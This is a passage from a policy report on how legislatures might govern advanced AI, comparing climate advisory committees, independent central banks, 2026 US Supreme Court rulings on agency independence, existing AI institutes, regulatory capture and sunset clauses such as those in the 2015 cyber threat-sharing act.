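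The committee is easier to copy than the budgets. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so officials can add up a country's emissions and compare the total with a limit. AI has no such unit. Companies and researchers have proposed measures of capability but have not agreed on one. Parliament could cap the computing power that developers use for training, but better algorithms would let them build a stronger model under the same cap.

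The twelve-year notice is too long if the early forecasts are right. An AI budget that Parliament set in December 2026 would begin around 2038, roughly a decade after the date Sentinel now expects. If the expert panel's median of 2050 is right, there would be time for two or three budgets, provided someone had found a way to measure AI by then.

A government could instead set short-term targets for its own preparations, which it can measure. It might promise that by the end of 2027 its testers will examine every new frontier model before release, or finish each examination within 30 days. An independent committee could report every month on whether the government had kept its promise. Such a target would not limit what companies build, but a minister who missed it would have to explain why within weeks rather than decades later.

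An AI advisory body could be in place before the decision window opens if ministers don't wait for a statute. The Climate Change Act took 20 months to go from the government's first draft, in March 2007, to law, in November 2008. At that pace, an AI act that ministers drafted in January 2027 would pass in September 2028, too late for the AI Futures Project's dates. But the Climate Change Committee began work in shadow form before Parliament had passed the act. Ministers could appoint AI advisers the same way within a few months and give them a legal basis later.

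An AI committee could publish a warning at any time without a vote, but someone else would need the power to make a company stop. The climate timetable would also be far too slow. The climate committee's yearly report is due by the end of June and the government's reply by mid-October. The AI Futures Project moved its central forecast by about a year in less time than there is between those dates. An AI committee would have to report whenever a new model changed its assessment, and ministers might have two weeks to reply. If a climate recommendation fails, the climate committee can repeat it the next year, but an AI committee's advice might be useless by then.

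An AI equivalent of Britain's Climate Change Committee looks more likely to survive a change of government than AI targets or any rule that placed a visible burden on voters or a powerful industry. The committee has outlasted seven changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party, and Australia's equivalent survived a government that wanted to abolish it. In Britain, surviving a change of government matters mainly if dangerous AI arrives after the next general election.

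Accountability is the design's strongest point, because ministers would still decide and voters could see whether they had ignored a warning. But an AI committee would find it harder to publish its evidence than a climate committee does, because some test results would help attackers and others would be company secrets. The committee could publish its conclusions and show the full evidence to a small cross-party group of MPs.

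Choosing members would also be harder for an AI advisory body than for a climate one. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, or used to, and may own shares in them. The Climate Change Committee requires its members to disclose conflicts of interest. For AI, disclosure might not be enough, but barring anyone with a financial stake would exclude some of the best-informed candidates. A government could hire those people as staff or call them as witnesses, and let only members with no financial stake vote on recommendations.

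## Independent agencies

Britain's Climate Change Committee can warn ministers but cannot overrule them. A legislature can go further by giving an agency the power to decide and making its leaders hard to dismiss. Central banks are the best-studied case. In most rich democracies, the central bank sets interest rates without the government's approval, even though a well-timed cut could help the party in power win an election.

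### Why promises about inflation fail

Nordhaus blamed forgetful voters and vote-seeking politicians for inflation. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem that would remain even if a government wanted only what was best for the public. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

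One of their examples was a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government says it will not pay for flood defences there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government pays. People foresee this, so they build there.

Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) applied the idea to inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*. In a simplified version, unemployment u falls below its normal rate uₙ only if inflation π is higher than people expected, πᵉ:

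u = uₙ − (π − πᵉ)

The government would like unemployment to be k points below normal, but it also dislikes inflation. It tries to minimise the loss

L = (u − uₙ + k)² + bπ²

where b measures how much it dislikes inflation. Whatever people expect, its best choice is

π = (k + πᵉ) / (1 + b)

Suppose that normal unemployment is 5%, the government wants 3% (so k = 2), and b = 0.5. If people expect no inflation, the government chooses 1.3% inflation, and unemployment falls to 3.7%. People then learn to expect 1.3%, so the government chooses 2.2%, and so on until inflation reaches k/b, or 4%. Once people expect 4%, the government has no reason to go higher, and unemployment is back at 5% despite the higher inflation.

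Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. With b = 2, that banker would choose 1% inflation.

| Situation | Inflation | Unemployment | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a promise of no inflation | 0% | 5% | 4 |
| Government breaks a promise that people believed | 1.3% | 3.7% | 1.3 |
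| People expect the government to break it | 4% | 5% | 12 |
| Independent banker decides | 1% | 5% | 4.5 |

The banker's dislike of inflation leads to higher unemployment in a crisis. If a shock would raise unemployment by three points, the government in this example would offset two of them, but the banker would offset only one. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker cares more about inflation than the public does, but still cares about jobs.

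### The evidence from central banks

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks by its ratings, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

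The comparison can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have punished any government that let prices rise, and might also have wanted an independent central bank. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other lenders, who lose from inflation, push for both low inflation and independence. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the central bank's governor changed was a better guide to inflation.

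Later studies support a smaller effect of central bank independence on inflation. In 2010 Klomp and de Haan combined 59 studies and found signs that favourable results were more likely to be published, but an effect remained after they allowed for this. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that independence reduced inflation most in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. Politicians under weak limits could ignore the law, while countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy. Independence also did not prevent the inflation of 2022, when prices rose by more than 9% in a year in the United States and more than 11% in Britain.

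A law that makes an agency independent probably helps, as long as politicians obey it. Central banks also benefited from having a job unusually well suited to independence.

### What made central banking easy to delegate

Central banks have a goal that anyone can check. The Bank of England's inflation target is 2%, and the government publishes a new inflation figure every month. If inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. AI regulators would have no such figure. If they blocked a model and no disaster followed, the public might never learn whether the model had been dangerous.

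Economists broadly agree that higher interest rates reduce inflation, though they argue about how much and how fast. An AI agency could stop a company from releasing a model, but it might not know which models to stop, because testers can miss a dangerous ability.

Central banks set interest rates about eight times a year. If they raise rates too far, they can start to reverse the mistake within weeks, and over the years they build a reputation. AI companies release new models often enough to give a regulator practice too. But the regulator's most important decision, perhaps whether to let a company have a superhuman AI researcher build its own successors, might come only once.

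Time inconsistency arises in AI policy, and an independent agency could help with it. In an invented example, a new model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits but cause $6 billion of expected harm unless the company first spent $1 billion on safeguards. The government threatens to block the model unless the company pays for them. Once the company has built the model without safeguards, releasing it still leaves the public $4 billion better off than blocking it, so the government gives in. The company expects this and never pays for the safeguards. If an agency had a legal duty to block the model without safeguards, the company would pay for them, and the net gain would be $9 billion.

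If the expected harm were $20 billion, a government that cared about the public would block the model anyway, and the company would know it. A government that counted only the harm expected before the next election might still give in to the company. An agency with a duty to block the model would therefore also help against electoral short-termism.

### How legislatures protect an agency

Until June 2026, American law gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection rules, some of the same protections as the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

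| | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five | Seven |
| Length of term | 7 years, staggered | 14 years, staggered |
| Grounds for removal | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | "For cause" |
| Party balance | At most three from one party | No rule |
| Money | Yearly appropriations and fees | Its own income |

Staggered terms limit how many members one president can choose. If every Federal Reserve governor served a full term, a seat would open every two years, so a one-term president would fill two of the seven. At the FTC the same president would fill about three of the five. In practice members often leave early, so presidents choose more. Limits on how many members can belong to one party guarantee that someone inside the agency has a reason to object in public. An agency with its own income can keep working when Congress fails to pass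 a budget.

All of this depends on the rule against dismissal. A fourteen-year term gives little protection if the president can end it on any afternoon.

### The rulings of June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. He wrote that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of neglect or malfeasance. The law had forbidden such dismissals since 1914, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

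Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. Since nobody can run a government alone, he argued, other officials must act for the president, and the president must be able to dismiss them. He said the first Congress accepted this in 1789. In 1935 the Court had treated the FTC as partly a legislature and partly a court, but Roberts pointed out that it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies for billions of dollars, all of which he classed as executive power.

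Roberts also argued that if the president controls every agency, voters know whom to blame and can vote that person out. He added that an agency freed from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead. He supported this point with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congresses and presidents had created protected agencies since 1887 because some decisions should depend on expertise as well as on who holds office. In 1914 supporters of the FTC wanted its policy to be continuous and unaffected by a change of president. If the agency had since gained too much power, the Court could have struck down the extra powers and left the protection in place.

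The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. By five votes to four, the Court let Cook stay in office while the case continues, because Trump had not explained the evidence to her or given her a chance to reply. It also held that the "cause" for removal must show unfitness for the job, not just that the president would prefer someone more agreeable. The lower courts still have to examine the allegation, so Trump may yet be able to remove her.

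The majority cited history to explain the different treatment. The country's first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, were also free of presidential control, and Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a bank's credit. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents before allowing another. An agency that licensed AI models would have difficulty finding such a precedent.

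### What Congress can still do

Congress might still be able to protect the head of an agency from removal by the president if the agency only investigates and reports. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court said that not every office carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The head of a body that tested AI models and published its findings for Congress might therefore qualify for this protection. The case would be weaker if the body could force companies to hand over their models, because the Court also said that an agency carrying out a law against private parties exercises executive power.

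The rules for removing junior officials are also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that older rulings let Congress limit the removal of some "inferior officers", who answer to someone below the president. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not say whether those rulings survive. A chief tester appointed by the Commerce Secretary might fall into this group, and could at least argue in court for protection from removal.

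Congress can also make dismissals less useful. It could require a *quorum*, the minimum number of members an agency needs to act, or more than a bare majority for important decisions. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, the law scholar Todd Phillips proposes a quorum that includes members of both parties. A president who fired the other party's members would then stop the agency from acting until the Senate confirmed replacements.

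Phillips's proposal constrains a president who wants to use an agency but helps one who wants it to do nothing. One reader pointed to the Federal Election Commission, which Trump was content to leave unable to act. An AI regulator whose main power was to stop dangerous models would face the same problem. Congress could reverse the effect by requiring companies to get the regulator's approval before selling a new frontier model, so that none could go on sale while the regulator lacked a quorum. That would pressure the president to fill the seats, but it would also hold back safe models.

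Agencies also have less visible protections. Feinstein, Freeman and Jacobs searched federal law for features that help agencies resist a president trying to divert them from their statutory mission, according to a summary of their article in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*. These features fall into four groups: financing, personnel rules, internal structure and links to outside bodies. Congress had given fewer of them to agencies whose leaders it had protected from dismissal, so some agencies that were among the most independent may now be among the least independent.

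An AI law should also state the agency's powers precisely. In recent years the Court has stopped agencies from using broad old laws to limit coal power, ban evictions or require vaccination or testing at work, as Just Security recounts. It might well do the same to an agency relying on a duty to "protect the public from advanced AI". A power to delay the release of a model that had failed a named test would be safer in court. Congress could also specify which powers end if a court strikes down the agency's protections. Otherwise the Court would probably follow its usual practice of removing the protections and leaving the powers, in effect giving them to the president.

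### Three AI bodies

The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the UK AI Security Institute are not independent regulators. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers but is part of the European Commission.

| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the Commerce Department | Decision of ministers | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
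| Place in government | Inside a standards agency | Inside the science department | Inside the Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand information and test models |
| Power over companies | None | None | The Commission can restrict a model or fine its maker |
| Protection from dismissal for its head | None specific to the post | None specific to the post | None specific to the post |

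PBS News describes the US centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no statute guarantees that independence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Later that year the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models. The centre seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

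The British institute has no more legal power than the American centre but seems to have more influence. Transformer notes that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Influence of this kind depends on personal access, which a new prime minister could withdraw without telling Parliament.

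Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict or withdraw a model. National elections do not directly change the Commission's leadership. But it negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and might enforce the rules less strictly to protect a deal, which an independent agency would have less reason to do.

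The American bills would establish the US centre in law but give it little authority. The House Science Committee (2026) bill requires the centre's director to evaluate defences against tampering and other attacks, and keeps agreements with developers voluntary. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also have the centre license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

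### How long an AI regulator would take to build

New agencies can open within about a year of the law that creates them. The FTC began work about six months after President Wilson signed its founding act in 1914. The Atomic Energy Commission took five months in 1946, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year from July 2010. Each took over staff or work from existing bodies. At that pace, an AI regulator that Congress created in October 2027, at the end of Leicht's legislative window, would open between March and October 2028. If it then needed two and a half years to write its first major rule, it would finish in late 2030 or 2031.

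Congress could save most of that time by writing the first rules into the law itself. Even so, the agency would be too late for the dates the AI Futures Project expects. It could be useful if the technology arrived in 2030 or 2031, and it would have ample time if the technology arrived around 2050.

Britain once gave an agency independence in practice within days of an election. Labour won on 1 May 1997, and five days later Gordon Brown, the new finance minister, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The law did not take effect until June 1998, but ministers accepted the bank's decisions in the meantime. They could do this because the bank already had the staff and the tools.

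Ministers could make a similar promise now, to act on the UK institute's findings unless they publish a reason not to. Without legal powers, the institute would still need companies to cooperate, and a new government could drop the promise. But the arrangement could start within weeks, and after a year it would give Parliament a tested model for a statute.

Unlike an advisory body, an established regulator with the right powers could act without a new vote in Congress, but quorum and supermajority rules would slow it down. A five-member commission that needs four votes can lose a week persuading one doubter. Congress could let the director order a short pause without a commission vote, with the pause ending after 30 days unless the commission confirmed it.

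After *Slaughter*, an American regulator would probably keep its statute when the presidency changes hands in January 2029, but it could lose its leaders. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) expects agency policy to swing more from one president to the next. Those swings could improve AI policy as easily as damage it. If Congress created a commission in 2027 and could still protect its members from removal for seven years, President Trump would nominate the first ones, and some could stay until 2034, even if a more cautious successor wanted to replace them.

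### The risk of capture

An agency protected from politicians can still fall under the influence of the industry it regulates, which economists call *capture*. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the first protected agency in Sotomayor's history, is a standard example. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek its abolition. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that he expected it to increasingly side with the railways as it aged.

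AI developers have several advantages that the railways lacked. A regulator, like an AI advisory committee, has to draw much of its expertise from the firms it supervises, and its staff may return to them. The regulator may also depend on these firms for evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator that relies on voluntary access cannot risk angering many of them.

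An agency with two conflicting missions is especially vulnerable. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the US centre out of the Commerce Department because the department exists to promote economic growth.

Presidential control is an uncertain defence against capture. A president can dismiss a commissioner who gets too close to the companies, but the companies can also lobby the president, which may be cheaper than winning over a whole commission. Giving the agency a legal right to test models would probably help more, because it would no longer need the companies' goodwill. Congress could also fund the agency through a levy based on each developer's size, because a fee for each approved model would give the agency a reason to approve more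 of them.

### Whether unelected officials should decide

González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* compares two ways of protecting long-term policy. *Insulating devices* move decisions or oversight to people who don't answer to voters. *Constraining devices* leave decisions with elected politicians but bind them to a rule that is hard to break, such as a constitutional duty or a tax reserved for one purpose.

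González-Ricoy thinks constraining devices generally work better than independent agencies. Freedom from elections does not make officials care about the future, and central bankers and judges seem to be as partisan as other citizens. Insulation can even make promises less reliable, because voters can't punish officials who break them. He cites survey experiments by Jacobs and Matthews in which constraining rules increased support for long-term investment but independent bodies did not. Jacobs and Matthews suggest this is because citizens don't know what the officials in charge want.

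Rules go out of date, but an agency's officials can respond to new information. This flexibility matters more for AI than for most subjects. A cap on training compute could be out of date within a year or two, while an agency could change its tests in a week. Flexibility also makes the agency harder to control. As González-Ricoy points out, the tighter the agency's instructions, the less it can use the flexibility that justified creating it.

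The democratic objection to delegating AI policy to independent agencies is that the largest questions about AI are about values. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in return for new medicines, or whether anyone should build superintelligent AI at all. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only if they can state a clear goal and the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. By this test, legislatures can just about delegate the setting of interest rates, although higher rates help savers at the expense of borrowers, but they should not delegate the decision to ban superintelligence.

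Officials can also excuse too much by appealing to the future. González-Ricoy quotes the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that speaking for future generations may give officials a "convenient and self-righteous way" to avoid their duties to people alive now. An AI regulator who believed that extinction was at stake could use that belief to justify almost any order.

A good argument for delegating decisions to independent agencies is that existing arrangements need a justification too. If no public body decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale, the company's executives will, and voters didn't choose them either. An agency at least has a legal mandate, published rules and a legislature that can abolish it. This argument is persuasive for decisions that companies now make alone, but it does not justify taking decisions away from a parliament that is willing and able to make them in time.

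A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the agency to judge whether a particular model exceeds it. González-Ricoy favours narrow duties that protect people's basic needs over a general duty to make the future as good as possible. For AI, the agency's duty might be to prevent a short list of disasters, such as engineered pandemics and the loss of human control. Elected politicians would still decide policy on jobs, copyright and the division of AI's profits.

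Elected politicians could also keep an emergency power to overrule the agency. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the Bank orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used the power. If ministers wanted to overrule a halt on AI, the halt should stay in force until Parliament had voted, because ministers can reverse a bad interest rate a month later but cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

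## Sunset clauses and the US law on sharing cyber threats

The 28-day limit on Treasury orders to the Bank of England works like a very short sunset clause. Legislatures put longer ones, often of three to ten years, into ordinary laws. Because of one such clause, American companies have twice lost the legal protection they rely on when they warn each other about cyber attacks, even though both parties support that protection.

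### What a sunset clause is for

Lawmakers often add an expiry date to win votes for a law whose effects they can't yet predict. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Some members worried about its new surveillance powers, so the sponsors set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a legislator thinks an AI law has a 40% chance of benefiting the public by 10 points a year and a 60% chance of doing equal harm. On average the law loses 2 points a year, or 40 points over twenty years, so she votes against it. Suppose instead that the law expires after three years and Congress renews it only if it works. The trial period loses 6 points on average, but the 40% chance of seventeen more good years is worth 68, for a net gain of 62, so she votes for it. Even if Congress failed to renew a working law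 half the time, the net gain would be 28 points.

A sunset clause depends on an honest review. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators can learn about the risk while the law is in force. But the review can become a formality. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary provisions permanent, which might mean that they had worked or that Congress had got used to them.

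Expiry dates also limit emergency powers, which a government might otherwise keep long after the emergency has passed.

### How an expiry date creates leverage

Opponents of a permanent law need a majority in both chambers, and usually the president's signature, to repeal it. Supporters of an expiring law need the same to renew it. If either side had a 30% chance of succeeding, a permanent law would have a 70% chance of surviving and an expiring one a 30% chance.

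Anyone who can delay the vote can therefore ask for something in return, even something unrelated to the law. In Texas, many state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to keep several of them open, including the board that licenses doctors, because he wanted a law on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session, as Patrick wanted, but the toilet bill failed and the agencies stayed open.

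Repeated expiry dates can also attract campaign money. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks let politicians collect contributions from the same companies at each renewal. An AI law that expired every three years would give the super-PACs on both sides a reason to spend each time it came up for renewal.

### What the 2015 act allows

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks for attacks, defend them, and share technical warnings with each other and the government. A warning might identify a malicious website or a new method of attack. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the main protections for a company that follows the act's rules:

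- Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the warning.
- Competitors can exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law.
- The public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests.

Participation is voluntary, and companies must remove personal information from threat data before sharing it. Privacy was one of the main worries in 2015, but recent official reviews have found no case of companies or agencies sharing personal information in breach of the act. The government also runs an automated system that passes warnings directly between computers.

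*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. An FBI official praised the telecoms companies for letting the bureau's technical teams in, but the companies might have done so without the act.

### Two lapses and four expiry dates

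Congress set the act to expire after ten years. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend it, but the Senate committee never voted on a renewal. The act expired on the night the government shut down, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). The shutdown resulted mainly from a dispute about health insurance subsidies.

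| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passes the act | 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October 2025 | First lapse begins | None |
| 12 November 2025 | The bill that ends the shutdown revives the act | 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | Second lapse begins | None |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renews the act, with effect back to 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
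| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill extends it | 11 December 2026 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second three days. Congress renewed the act each time in a spending bill, without the thorough review that a sunset clause is supposed to force. The lawyer Ashden Fein notes that in November 2025 Congress only replaced one date in the text with another.

The act needs updating as well as extending. The Congressional Research Service notes that it does not specifically mention AI, and that its definitions leave out some kinds of equipment that hackers now attack, such as industrial control systems. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share warnings. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the existing definitions could stretch to cover much of what AI requires. But he would like them to cover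 *distillation attacks*, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### The standoff in the Senate

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has refused to support a long renewal without an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people say. Paul objects to the Biden administration's contacts with those companies over posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the act, made some of those contacts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the act.

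According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the Trump administration wants a simple extension. So do 35 business groups, which wrote to Congress on 1 November asking for another ten years. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none.

Stopgaps help explain why the standoff has lasted more than a year. Suppose the act's supporters value a long renewal at 100 points and think that Paul's amendment would do 30 points of harm. If the only alternative were losing the act, they would accept the amendment and keep 70 points. But if a series of stopgaps, with occasional lapses, is worth 80 points to them, they do better by refusing. Paul cannot easily stop a bill that funds the whole government, and his opponents cannot easily get a long renewal past him.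 Each stopgap protects companies for a few months and reduces the pressure to settle the dispute.

In early December 2026 the act was days from expiring again. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Congress would probably pass another stopgap, lasting until February or March. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, described a larger Senate package that would fund the government into early 2027 and might include the defence bill. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Either measure could extend the act, but if both failed, it would probably lapse a third time.

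Paul will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is in line to replace him, has co-sponsored a simple ten-year extension. But *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) notes that Paul has blocked cybersecurity bills before while in the minority. He could still refuse unanimous consent, as he did for Kennedy's "kill switch" bill.

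### Whether companies shared less during the lapses

Sharing warnings remained legal after the act expired. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explains that companies lost the protections that came with sharing, so the firm advised them to involve their lawyers. The government's automated system kept running.

Two weeks into the first lapse, industry sources told Axios that companies were sending the government threat information more slowly because their lawyers had to discuss it first (*Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved*, 2025). A year later, Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

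This is evidence of a delay, not a collapse. It comes from interviews, and even a count of warnings would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse came during a shutdown, when much of the cyber agency's staff was on leave. The agency has also lost nearly a third of its workforce, and Daniel blames staffing and money for a fall in the number of alerts it sends. The second lapse began on a Saturday and ended on a Tuesday, so people had little time to change what they did.

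A delay of a few days can still be serious. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that in June the cyber agency gave federal departments as little as three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws. If a company's lawyers took four days to review a warning, it would arrive after that deadline. The business groups also argue that AI has shortened the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it.

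The February 2026 renewal retroactively covered anything companies had shared during the first lapse, but it came too late for warnings they had decided not to send. Companies could not have known in October that Congress would make the renewal retroactive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised clients to prepare for another lapse, which came within three months.

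Companies that had shared warnings for ten years could fall back on their contracts, habits and trusted contacts. AI developers have had less time to build arrangements for sharing the results of dangerous tests. Daniel thinks the uncertainty discouraged newcomers, and AI developers are more like them than like the established companies. A lapse might therefore do more damage in AI than it did in cyber security.

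### Laws that protect and laws that impose duties

Companies can still cooperate at their own risk after a law that protects them expires, and they have a reason to campaign for its return. If a law imposes duties on them, those duties end as soon as it expires, so a company that dislikes them can simply wait, or help to delay the vote on renewal, without having to persuade anyone that the law was wrong.

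The American ban on some semi-automatic guns, known as assault weapons, was a law of the second kind. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, but then rejected that bill. House leaders never held a vote on a renewal. The ban ended that September, seven weeks before a presidential election, and gun makers could sell the weapons again the next day.

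An expired duty can also disappear even when most of the people it binds would accept it. A federal programme required about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the industry's main trade group supported the extension. Paul, then in the minority, objected in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Government inspectors could no longer make plants fix security weaknesses, and two years later Congress still had not revived the programme. Congress revived the 2015 act within six weeks. Two laws are too few for a firm conclusion. The act was also helped by a shutdown that Congress had to end with a spending bill, though such a bill could have revived the chemical programme too.

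An AI law could grant a permission or impose a duty. Congress might let rival developers compare dangerous test results, or agree to delay a release, without breaking antitrust law. If that permission expired halfway through a joint delay, each company would have to abandon the agreement or risk a lawsuit. If a duty to report incidents or submit to audits lapsed, Congress could later order companies to report what had happened in the meantime, but it could not recall a model that a company had released without an audit.

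Congress could put antitrust protection for developers and an audit requirement in the same law, with the same expiry date. Developers that wanted to keep the protection would then have a reason to support renewing the audits as well. This would make renewal of the audits more likely, though a later Congress could still renew the protection without them.

### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

The best-known expiry date in AI policy was in a proposal that failed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Cruz and another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but Blackburn then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the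 bill.

The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz and other supporters of the freeze voted to remove it after the deal had collapsed. By November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules, China Exports, Youth Safety Lead Year-End Tech Agenda* (2025) listed overriding state AI laws among the issues facing Congress that December. Blackburn now has her own federal package to limit state laws, but it stalled during 2026. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* notes that she is leaving the Senate after running for governor, an office where she might support such state laws herself.

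| Law or proposal | What expires or comes up for review | When |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | Ban on enforcing most state AI laws | After ten years (rejected) |
| Great American AI Act | Suspension of state laws on AI development | After three years (not passed) |
| Utah AI Policy Act | The whole act, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI | July 2027, extended from May 2025 |
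| National AI Initiative Act | Coordination of federal AI research | January 2031 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's power to update parts of the law, such as the threshold for the riskiest models | August 2029, but renews itself unless Parliament or member governments object |
| California SB 53 | Definitions of the models and developers the law covers | Yearly review from January 2027, no expiry |

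When a freeze on state laws ends, the states get their powers back unless Congress acts, so the companies that benefit from the freeze need a new vote to extend it. At first they have little reason to accept federal duties, because no state can regulate them. As the end approaches, a federal law may look better to them than fifty state ones. A three-year freeze would therefore give companies a reason to negotiate much sooner than a ten-year one. Even three years could be too long, because if Congress passed the Great American AI Act in October 2027, the freeze would last until October 2030, well past the dates when the AI Futures Project and Sentinel expect dangerous AI.

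### Alternatives to automatic expiry

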